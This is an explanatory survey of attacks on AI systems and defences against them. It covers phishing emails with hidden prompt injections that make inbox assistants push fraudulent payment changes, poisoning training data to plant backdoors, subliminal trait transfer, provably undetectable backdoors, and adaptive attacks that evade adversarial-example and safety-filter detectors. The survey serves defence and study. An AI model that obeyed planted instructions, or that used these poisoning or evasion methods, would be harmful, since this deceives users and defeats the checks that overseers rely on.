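On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that one message carried a password-protected attachment, which filters struggle to inspect, and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. In another example, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

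Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's article does not report how often assistants complied. The invoice example shows why a fraudster might try this. An employee may be suspicious of a stranger's email asking for payments to go to a new account. If the same request appears in a list of tasks from the company's own assistant, the employee may not realise that it came from the stranger. Opening the email might not help, because the visible part is an ordinary invoice.

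### What providers and users can check

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a provider solves once and moves on from. Each available check covers part of the problem.

If an assistant shows its sources, a user can open the page and check whether it supports the summary, which exposes claims that somebody added in hidden text. Showing sources helps less against promotion. Many of the companies in Microsoft's report wanted assistants to cite them, so a list of sources would present the result of the manipulation as evidence. A website can also send one version of a page to assistants and another to people, so a user who checks sees a clean page.

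Providers can remove undisplayed text before the model receives it. They have to either apply the page's style rules before discarding them or extract the text from a picture of the page, as Microsoft's email filter can and one of the résumé detectors did. But some hidden text is legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind users. The first version of Microsoft's search flagged emails containing the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis contain the same invisible characters that attackers use to hide text. Filtering also doesn't remove visible false claims, like the $3 fee, or stop requests that arrive through a link. A provider could show the user the complete request from a link, wait for the user to send it, and ask again before storing anything.

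Microsoft notes that most assistants have a setting that lets users review what the assistant remembers, and advises them to delete entries they don't recognise. Users would probably notice praise for a company they have never dealt with. They might miss a planted note that they prefer short answers, because it looks like something they might have said, and that note could do more harm. A provider could make the review easier by recording when each note was stored and which message or page it came from. Clearing the whole memory is certain to remove planted notes, but it also deletes the useful ones.

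Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. Zscaler's agent had no approval step and no spending limit, so its four payments show what can happen without safeguards, not how a careful company's agent would behave. Approval helps only if the person checks more than the assistant's explanation. A developer may well approve a request for a $3 licence key, since the fraudster designed the visible page to persuade people too. An employee who sees new bank details can phone the supplier, using a number from an old contract rather than the one on the invoice.

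## Training data and models altered in ways inspection misses

Someone who alters a model's training data, or the finished model, can influence the answers that every user gets, whereas a company that plants a note in an assistant's memory influences only one user's later answers. The attacker doesn't need to touch anyone's ballot, scan or inbox, so the inputs are genuine and checking them doesn't help. Once people know about the attack, they have reason to doubt everything the model has produced.

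Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Outsiders write much of this material, since anybody can publish a web page and developers often get fine-tuning examples from contractors. Altering the material to change the resulting model is called data poisoning. A poisoned model may go wrong whenever a certain topic comes up, or it may have a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

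### False medical claims in the training text

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on one topic. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, spread over 2,000 articles.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8% after a model was poisoned. The wording does not make clear whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a relative increase would raise that to about 10.5%, and an increase in percentage points would raise it to 14.8%. The poisoned model's scores did not change on standard language benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models.

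A benchmark can miss damage like this. Suppose a medical test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about vaccines, and poisoning makes the model fail an extra 5% of those 20. That is one more wrong answer, which lowers the model's score by a tenth of a percentage point. For a model that scores about 80%, the choice of questions alone shifts the score by more than a full point.

Alber's team had more success checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. (The review also gives an F1 score, which combines these two figures, of 85.7%. That would fit 80.3% rather than 81.3%, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) The graph is an independent check as long as the attacker can't edit it, and using it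 doesn't require knowing whether the model is poisoned.

As with hidden text in résumés, most flags would be false alarms in a service where harmful answers are rare. If half of the test answers were harmful but only 1% of the service's answers are, about 4% of the flags would be correct. A hospital could still use the check to hold back flagged answers until someone reviews them.

A false answer about vaccines doesn't show that anybody attacked the model. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the research, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data", and plenty of that data is wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health systems, warns that staff may also mistake a defect from training for an attack on the running system, and then search the prompts and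 logs for evidence that isn't there.

An attacker who gets hold of a finished model can alter it directly, without poisoning any training text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false facts into a medical model this way, and the errors spread to related answers.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

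Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text of each. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

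The backdoor worked at every model size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents. The table shows the small share of the training text these documents made up when a model was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
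| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. An earlier experiment had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest of these models.

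Gibberish is harmless to test but easy to notice. Textbooks would class it as an attack on availability more than on integrity, since nobody would act on the output. The team therefore tested two other behaviours. In one experiment, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the other, the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models would comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

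Souly and colleagues write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". They did not put the models they had poisoned in pretraining through the fine-tuning that developers normally do before release, and earlier studies disagree about whether backdoors survive it. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The researchers also did not test complicated behaviour, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in a particular situation, which might take more examples. Leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant number of examples to them is an extrapolation.

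This result may not hold for misinformation either. A made-up trigger phrase never appears in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts what a model learns about it from the poisoned documents. But clean text does contain true claims about vaccines that contradict false ones, and a larger collection contains more of them. An attacker who wants to change answers about a well-known subject may therefore need to poison a fixed share of the text after all, though neither study settles this.

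Reading the training data is hardly a practical way to find 250 poisoned documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest collection in the study has 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, inspectors would have to read about 3.1 million documents chosen at random. At a minute each, that is about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Software can easily filter out gibberish, but a well-written article containing false medical claims looks like any other article.

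### What a test set can't show

A small random sample can expose an attack on ballots because the attacker has to get a sizeable share of them misread. A backdoor, however, has to work only on the inputs that the attacker submits later, which may be one in ten million or fewer. If the trigger appeared in one in ten million ordinary inputs, a tester would need to sample about 30 million of them for a 95% chance of finding it. The attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain.

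Souly's fine-tuned models with the backdoor did about as well on standard language tests as models without it, and they mostly refused harmful requests even when the prompt contained something similar to the trigger. A good benchmark score is evidence that a model is competent on the kind of question in the benchmark. It is very weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model, because an attacker who wants people to use it has good reason to preserve its ordinary performance.

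### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Developers increasingly use one model to write training data for another, and a model can pass on some traits through data that looks unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained other text or had the wrong format. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never received the instruction about cats, but when they asked for its favourite animal, it often named the cat.

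Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if teacher and student share a base model. One proposed explanation for this condition is that unrelated tokens can be entangled inside a model, so that anything that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers, such as 087, slightly more likely. A teacher that favours owls would then write these numbers a little too often, and a student that learned to write them would also move towards owls. A model from another family would have different entanglements, so learning to write the same numbers would not move it towards owls.

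Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports that the original method passed on a preference in only one of four models, and failed when the trait was a whole statement, such as that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did not find the effect in Llama 3.1. In its main experiments, the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original unchanged. The addition's rank determines how many independent ways it can change the model. The effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when the team fine-tuned the whole model.

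Feng and colleagues traced part of this result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Nief's team had used the same rate for every rank, but small additions need a higher one. With the rate adjusted, the smallest additions passed on the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The 87% is a best case, since the team reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. With 500,000 lists, even full fine-tuning passed on the preference strongly, so the effect is clearly not an artefact of LoRA.

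Nief also found that the preference appeared mainly when the student got the same standing instructions in use as in training. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the instructions from its training and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before any training. Feng's team kept the instructions the same throughout, so its results don't affect this finding. An attacker who poisons a public dataset can't control what instructions a service will later give the model, and a tester whose instructions differ from those used in training may see nothing unusual.

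A direct question can also miss most of the effect. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen", the name of the model, when asked to name their favourite animal in one word. The same students mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests.

The requirement of a shared base model is also somewhat looser than it first appeared. Feng's team found weak transfer between different base models. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of writing numbers, and filters remove every answer that refers to the preference. This variant does work across models. Follow-up research found that this was because the remaining answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often find by reading them.

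Feng's team also tested a method that alters no text. The attacker takes an existing collection of paired answers, a better and a worse one for each question. They measure how much telling a model that it loves owls increases its preference for the better answer in each pair, and keep only the pairs with the largest increases. A student model trained on those pairs can come to favour owls. Checking each pair against the original collection will show only that it is genuine, because the influence comes entirely from which pairs were removed.

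Most of this evidence concerns trivial preferences in fairly small models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to preferences about faces and to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that process images. Feng and colleagues also cite a newer paper by Dubiński and colleagues, *Beyond owls*. According to its subtitle, learned capabilities and backdoors can pass between models in the same way. If that holds up, a developer would need to know which model wrote a dataset as well as what is in it. Developers can't tell from the data alone whether it will alter a model, because the same lists of numbers can have a strong effect under one training method and almost none under another.

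### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The attacks described so far are undetectable in the everyday sense that people and common tests miss them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the word mathematically. In its example, a bank hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it. Snoogle can then sell this service to people who want a loan.

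The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish Snoogle's model from one that an honest company trained. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the weaker, black-box form of the definition, the tester can only submit applications and see the decisions. In the stronger, white-box form, the tester can examine every number inside the model and still can't do noticeably better than guessing.

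Snoogle can build the black-box form with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in any reasonable time, even after seeing many signed ones.

Snoogle adds a signature checker to the loan model. The checker treats some insignificant digits in an application, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a signature on most of the application. In an ordinary application, these digits don't form a valid signature and the checker does nothing. When Snoogle has replaced them with a valid signature, the checker overrides the model and approves the loan. If random digits have a one in 2^128 chance of forming a valid signature, a bank could test a billion applications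 a second for the age of the universe and would almost certainly never trigger the override.

The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same unproved assumption. The construction doesn't hide the checker, so an expert who examined the model might notice it. But even that expert could not find an application that triggers it, and a customer who has bought one altered application can't use it to forge another.

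The white-box form needs stronger assumptions and a much simpler model. In one of the two constructions, the network computes a large number of random features of the input, φ₁ to φₘ, and training only decides how much weight w each of them gets:

decision = sign of (w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

Snoogle runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. It picks features that look random but share a secret k, such that adding k to any application reverses the sign of every feature. The sum then changes sign, and a rejection becomes an approval. Telling these features from truly random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The other construction relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a faint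 pattern planted in random data.

Here a customer can learn k by subtracting the original application from the altered one. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both impossible to copy and undetectable to someone who inspects the model's internals.

The proofs are sound given their assumptions, but the paper's summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" goes further than they do. They show that a dishonest trainer can build some backdoors that no efficient test will find. They do not show that the backdoors people plant in practice are of this kind. The white-box proofs cover networks with a single layer of random features, whereas developers of modern models keep adjusting every layer during training, and whether such a backdoor would survive that is unknown. (The signature backdoor can. Goldwasser and colleagues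 prove that Snoogle can rebuild any network so that further training by the usual method leaves it exactly as it was.)

### What a poisoner can't do

Snoogle trains the model itself, which gives it far more control than somebody who only puts false documents on the web. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters. Suppose an attacker can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned from those examples to tell the two apart. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker can't plant it either.

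Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. When the secret was simple, the attacker and the defender both succeeded more often as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger. These might come from an investigation after an attack or from testers looking for weaknesses, but there may be none before an attacker first uses a well-chosen trigger. Kaneko's result is also about working out the rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't contradict the 2022 proofs, because Snoogle builds its backdoor through the model's design or its random numbers, not through labels.

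### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors propose adding random noise to each application several times and averaging the model's answers. If the signature is in the last digits of the loan amount, shifting the amount by a few hundred dollars destroys the signature, while an honest application should get much the same answer.

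This works if the correct decision changes only gradually with the input and the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Snoogle could learn how much noise the bank uses and make larger changes, or encode the signature so that it survives some noise. The bank could add more noise, but that would also make the model worse at judging honest applications.

The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and require proof that Snoogle followed an agreed training procedure. That would rule out cheating with the random features, but it helps only a customer who knows exactly how the training should go and is renting computing power. A bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise couldn't write the procedure down.

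In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Two of them also co-wrote the original paper. The techniques are inspired by random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets the answer to any one question be worked out from the answers to other questions chosen at random.

As a toy example, suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 99, and the correct answer is the last two digits of seven times the input. For an input of 20, the answer is 40, from 140. A model has a backdoor that makes it answer 20 wrongly and everything else correctly. To get the answer for 20 without submitting it, the user picks a random number, say 50, and asks about 70 (20 + 50) and 50. The model answers 90 (from 490) and 50 (from 350), and the difference is 40, the correct answer for 20.

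Only two of the hundred possible random numbers, 0 and 20, lead back to the corrupted input. If the user repeats the procedure five times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority result, the chance of a wrong result is below one in 10,000. The attacker can choose which input to corrupt but can't choose the user's questions. Neither this procedure nor any of the methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues requires seeing inside the model, so a bank could use a method of this kind on a model that it can only query.

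The method requires a known rule relating the correct answers to different questions. In the toy example, the user knew that the answers for 70 and 50 must differ by the answer for 20. A bank or hospital would need a comparable rule for its own task, and a model that is right about most of the random questions. Some numerical tasks may have such a rule, but it is hard to think of one that would give the correct diagnosis for a chest X-ray from the diagnoses for other images picked at random.

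## Whether software can detect what people cannot

Software can find hidden text in a résumé by comparing the characters in the file with a picture of the page, because both come from the file. A photograph altered with faint noise comes without its original, so a detector has to look for statistical traces, such as pixel patterns that are rare in natural pictures or unusual activity inside the classifier. This might work, since software can measure differences too small for people to see, but an attacker can measure them too and adjust the noise until the detector no longer flags the photograph.

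### Ten detectors re-tested

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Some were neural networks trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Others used statistical tests, and others blurred the image or randomly varied the classifier to check whether the answer stayed the same.

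The first tests assumed an attacker who doesn't know that a detector is in place. One of the trained networks caught 98.5% of the altered digits. On photographs, catching 70% of the altered images meant wrongly flagging 40% of the natural ones. Even against this attacker, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than researchers had believed.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it, defeated all ten detectors. The adaptive attack succeeded every time against the network that had caught 98.5% of the altered digits, with changes only 10% larger on average. Five of the detectors made the classifier no harder to attack, and three made it slightly harder. The other two made it meaningfully harder only on simple images such as digits.

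The most resistant detector ran the classifier about 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it mostly failed, since the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found out why the search was getting stuck, changed it, and then fooled the detector 98% of the time. On photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still invisible. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly strong defence. (The ballot classifier that seemed perfectly robust until the team attacked its raw scores is a similar case.)

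These detectors and classifiers are long out of date, but the experiment changed what counts as a proper test. A detector that catches attackers who ignore it may still miss almost all of those who try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner also advised researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of natural images. Overall accuracy can be high despite many false alarms, which are the main problem when attacks are rare, as with résumés.

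### Why detecting is about as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images isn't much easier than classifying them correctly. Researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier, since a detector only has to refuse to answer when something is wrong. Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε could use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, though the classifier might be far too slow to use.

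In this theorem, a robust detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It must classify the original image x correctly, and it must either correctly classify or reject every altered version within distance ε of x.

Now suppose an attacker alters x by at most ε/2 to produce the image x̂. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's answer, which is right because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that image.

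The search can't come up empty, because the original x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route),

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector must either reject x′ or classify it correctly. It didn't reject x′, so it classified x′ correctly. If the detector is robust on only some share of images, the same argument shows that the classifier is robust on at least that share.

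The search makes the classifier slow. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If ε is 8 of 255 brightness levels, the classifier may have to search changes of up to 4 levels in either direction. Each number then has nine possible values, so the whole image has about 10^2931 possible versions, too many for any computer to try.

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a claim of robust detection is plausible. The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible, and the classifier it constructs isn't practical. Nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust by letting them compute for longer on each image, and some evidence suggests that they lack training data, which the construction doesn't add. If a detector's results seem to imply an extraordinarily robust classifier, the more likely explanation is that the detector was tested against a weak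 attack.

He applied this to 14 published detectors. One was claimed to handle at least 75% of small photographs correctly against changes of size 2.9, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that size, 1.45, where the best classifier then known reached 30%. Another detector was claimed to withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, which is often enough to turn one digit into another.

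The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best of the time. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of the 12 but not all. One implied robustness of at least 7% when the best classifier had 5%, and another implied at least 98% when the best had 94%. His figures for the detectors are lower bounds, so the original claims may have been stronger. Most of the 14 papers included no test against an adaptive attacker.

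Conversely, the theorem shows that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to changes of ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. It is also slow, and it rejects some natural images. Being able to reject images therefore lets a defender withstand changes about twice as large. Results from methods with a mathematical guarantee closely match this factor of two. On small photographs, one such detector guaranteed the right answer or a rejection for 37% of images against changes of 8 brightness levels, and one such classifier guaranteed the right answer for 39% against changes of 4 levels.

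The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that only has to catch careless attackers, and such a detector can still be useful. The theorem also applies only if the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a visible patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. Software detects hidden text in documents fairly well, but this is consistent with the theorem because software can also easily read such a document correctly, by dropping whatever isn't on the page.

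### A detector for a robot's predictions

A more recent detector seems more likely to withstand adaptive attackers. Some robots use a world model, a network that predicts from the current camera image what the camera will show over the next few moments. Other software can use the prediction to choose an action or to stop the robot. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) altered the camera image slightly to make the model's prediction wrong, and then tried to detect the bad predictions.

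The world model in this test makes its predictions by removing noise in steps, as the weather model GenCast does. The detector passes the finished prediction back to the model and measures how strongly the model would still correct it. Predictions with smeared objects or ghost images need more correction than natural-looking ones. The method requires no clean prediction for comparison, and the detector needs no training of its own.

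The researchers report an AUC of 0.89 at the smallest budget in their detection test and 1.00 at two larger ones. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean predictions, the detector caught 62% of the attacks at the smallest budget and all of them at the larger ones. Tramèr points out that an AUC alone does not imply a useful bound on robustness. Even a 5% false alarm rate would interrupt a robot about once in every 20 clean predictions.

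Chen and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker who tries to distort the prediction while keeping the suspicion score low. They varied the weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. The table shows the results. A distortion of 0 means the clean and attacked predictions have the same direction, and larger values mean a greater change.

| Weight on evasion | Distortion | Share of full distortion | AUC |
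|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 56% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.06 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the defence holds because the attacker can't evade the detector without giving up the distortion. At an AUC of 0.31, the attacked predictions mostly look less suspicious than the clean ones, yet the attacker keeps 56% of the distortion. An attacker who only wanted to reach 0.5, where the detector is no better than guessing, could probably keep about two-thirds. In another of the paper's tests, a prediction counted as untrustworthy if its distortion was above 0.1, and 0.156 is still above that.

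The operator could also flag predictions that look suspiciously natural, which would catch the attacks in the last row. But an attacker who knew this would aim for an ordinary score instead of a very low one.

The adaptive test was also small. It covered four tasks, all in simulation, and only one way of combining the attacker's two aims. Carlini and Wagner's experience with the randomised detector shows that the first combination tried can be misleading. In a related experiment, Chen's team tested a safety gate that stops the robot when a prediction looks corrupted. Its AUC was 1.00 in a pilot with three cases, but 0.771 with 179 cases.

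It is also unclear how much the detected attacks matter. The detection test used a model from a robot that keeps correcting itself from new camera images, and even a strong attack lowered the robot's success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%. The attack did serious harm to a different system, which chose among several actions by comparing their predicted results. On one task, that system succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts under attack and in 14 of 20 with random noise of the same size. The detection figures don't come from that system, and the limit on the attack's size there was a tenth of the smallest limit in the detection test, although the two scales may not be comparable.

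Chen and colleagues argue that distorting a prediction necessarily makes it look unnatural. Smeared objects do look unnatural, but a false prediction can also look natural, like the forecast in which Cyclone Amphan rained itself out at sea. In their experiments, an attacker could hardly steer the robot's prediction towards a chosen false scene, which is reassuring for now. If attackers get better at steering predictions, testing whether a prediction looks natural won't help much.

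### Making a detector raise false alarms

Once a service acts on a detector's alarms, an attacker can do harm by triggering them. When Chen's team attacked the safety gate, the robot's effective success rate fell by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the setting.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack on the safety filters that screen pictures and requests before a chatbot receives them. The attacker takes a harmless picture, such as a street scene, adds noise that makes a filter classify it as unsafe, and posts it online. Other people download it and use it in ordinary requests, which the filter blocks. The attacker can't know what these people will ask, so the picture has to trigger the filter whatever text comes with it.

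The team tested four filters with everyday photographs and changes of up to 8 or 16 out of 255 brightness levels. With requests that the attacker had not seen, the filters rejected between 70% and 86% of the altered pictures and almost none of the originals. The attacker could also choose which category of harm a filter reported. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter from Meta, classified about 81% of harmless pictures as violent crime when the noise was designed to produce that result.

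Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible and support this with example pictures and a computed similarity score, but they report no test with people. They also assume a white-box attacker, which is realistic for filters that anybody can download. Pictures made for one filter triggered the others less than 4% of the time, so a service that keeps its filter private is much harder to attack this way. Ordinary image processing gave limited protection, even though the attacker had not prepared for it. Compressing the picture lowered one filter's rejection rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing it lowered the rate to 61%.

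The paper classes the attack as a failure of availability, since people can't use the service. The attack can also be a failure of integrity, because an outsider has secretly chosen the filter's output. If the service records that a user uploaded violent material, that record is false.

False alarms can also hide real ones. As an invented example, suppose a filter checks 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of these and wrongly flags about 100 others, so nearly half of its alarms are correct. If 1,000 of the harmless requests contain altered pictures and the filter rejects 78% of them, it raises another 780 false alarms, and only about 9% of all alarms are correct. Staff who review the alarms may stop taking them seriously or switch the filter off.

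### Answers that cannot change within a radius

A service doesn't need to know whether somebody has altered an image if no small alteration could have changed the answer. Randomized smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offers a guarantee of this kind. The software adds different random noise to many copies of the input and reports the most common answer.

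Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the winning one to a share p of all possible noisy copies. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the reported answer, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64.

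The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud, and succeeds if more than half of it lands in the region that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The best arrangement for the attacker is a flat boundary straight ahead, with all of the wrong class behind it. Since 10% of the cloud is already behind the boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. Even then, a change of 0.3 leaves the winning class with about 75% of the votes, and its share falls to 50% only at 0.64.

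The argument holds for any classifier, whatever its size, and however clever the attacker is. It also holds whether the service received the original image or the altered one. If the service computes a radius of 0.64 around the image it received, and the original is within that radius, both images get the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because a classifier can be consistently wrong about an unaltered image.

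Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. The table shows it for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports the newer figures, which are for ordinary smoothing with a network that first removes much of the noise.

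| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. In the newer results, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 74.4% to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues propose choosing the noise separately for each image. Their method beat an earlier one of the same kind at most radii, but on ImageNet ordinary smoothing with σ at 0.5 did better than theirs at every radius up to 1.5.

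These radii are small. The distance is again the square root of the summed squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only about two-thirds of a level within that distance. The attack on safety filters could change every value by up to 8 levels, which on an image of that size could add up to a distance of about 12, far beyond any radius in the table.

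A certificate stated in one kind of distance can't be read as protection against attacks whose limit is stated in another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a certificate with attacks of this sort for software that detects network intruders. Its classifier withstood the tested attacks more often than the certificate promised, but the paper describes this as only a consistency check, because the attack limited each individual change and the certificate limits the total distance.

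Simple images are easier to protect. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25. Ballot bubbles are also simple, but the election experts accepted a limit of 16 levels on each of 2,000 pixels, which allows a distance of up to 2.8, more than twice that radius.

Computing the certificate takes time because the software can't know p exactly, so it has to run the classifier many times and use a cautious lower estimate of p. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993. With σ at 0.5, this limits the radius to about 1.6, however robust the classifier is. In the 2025 results, ordinary smoothing at this setting certified no images at a radius of 2.0.

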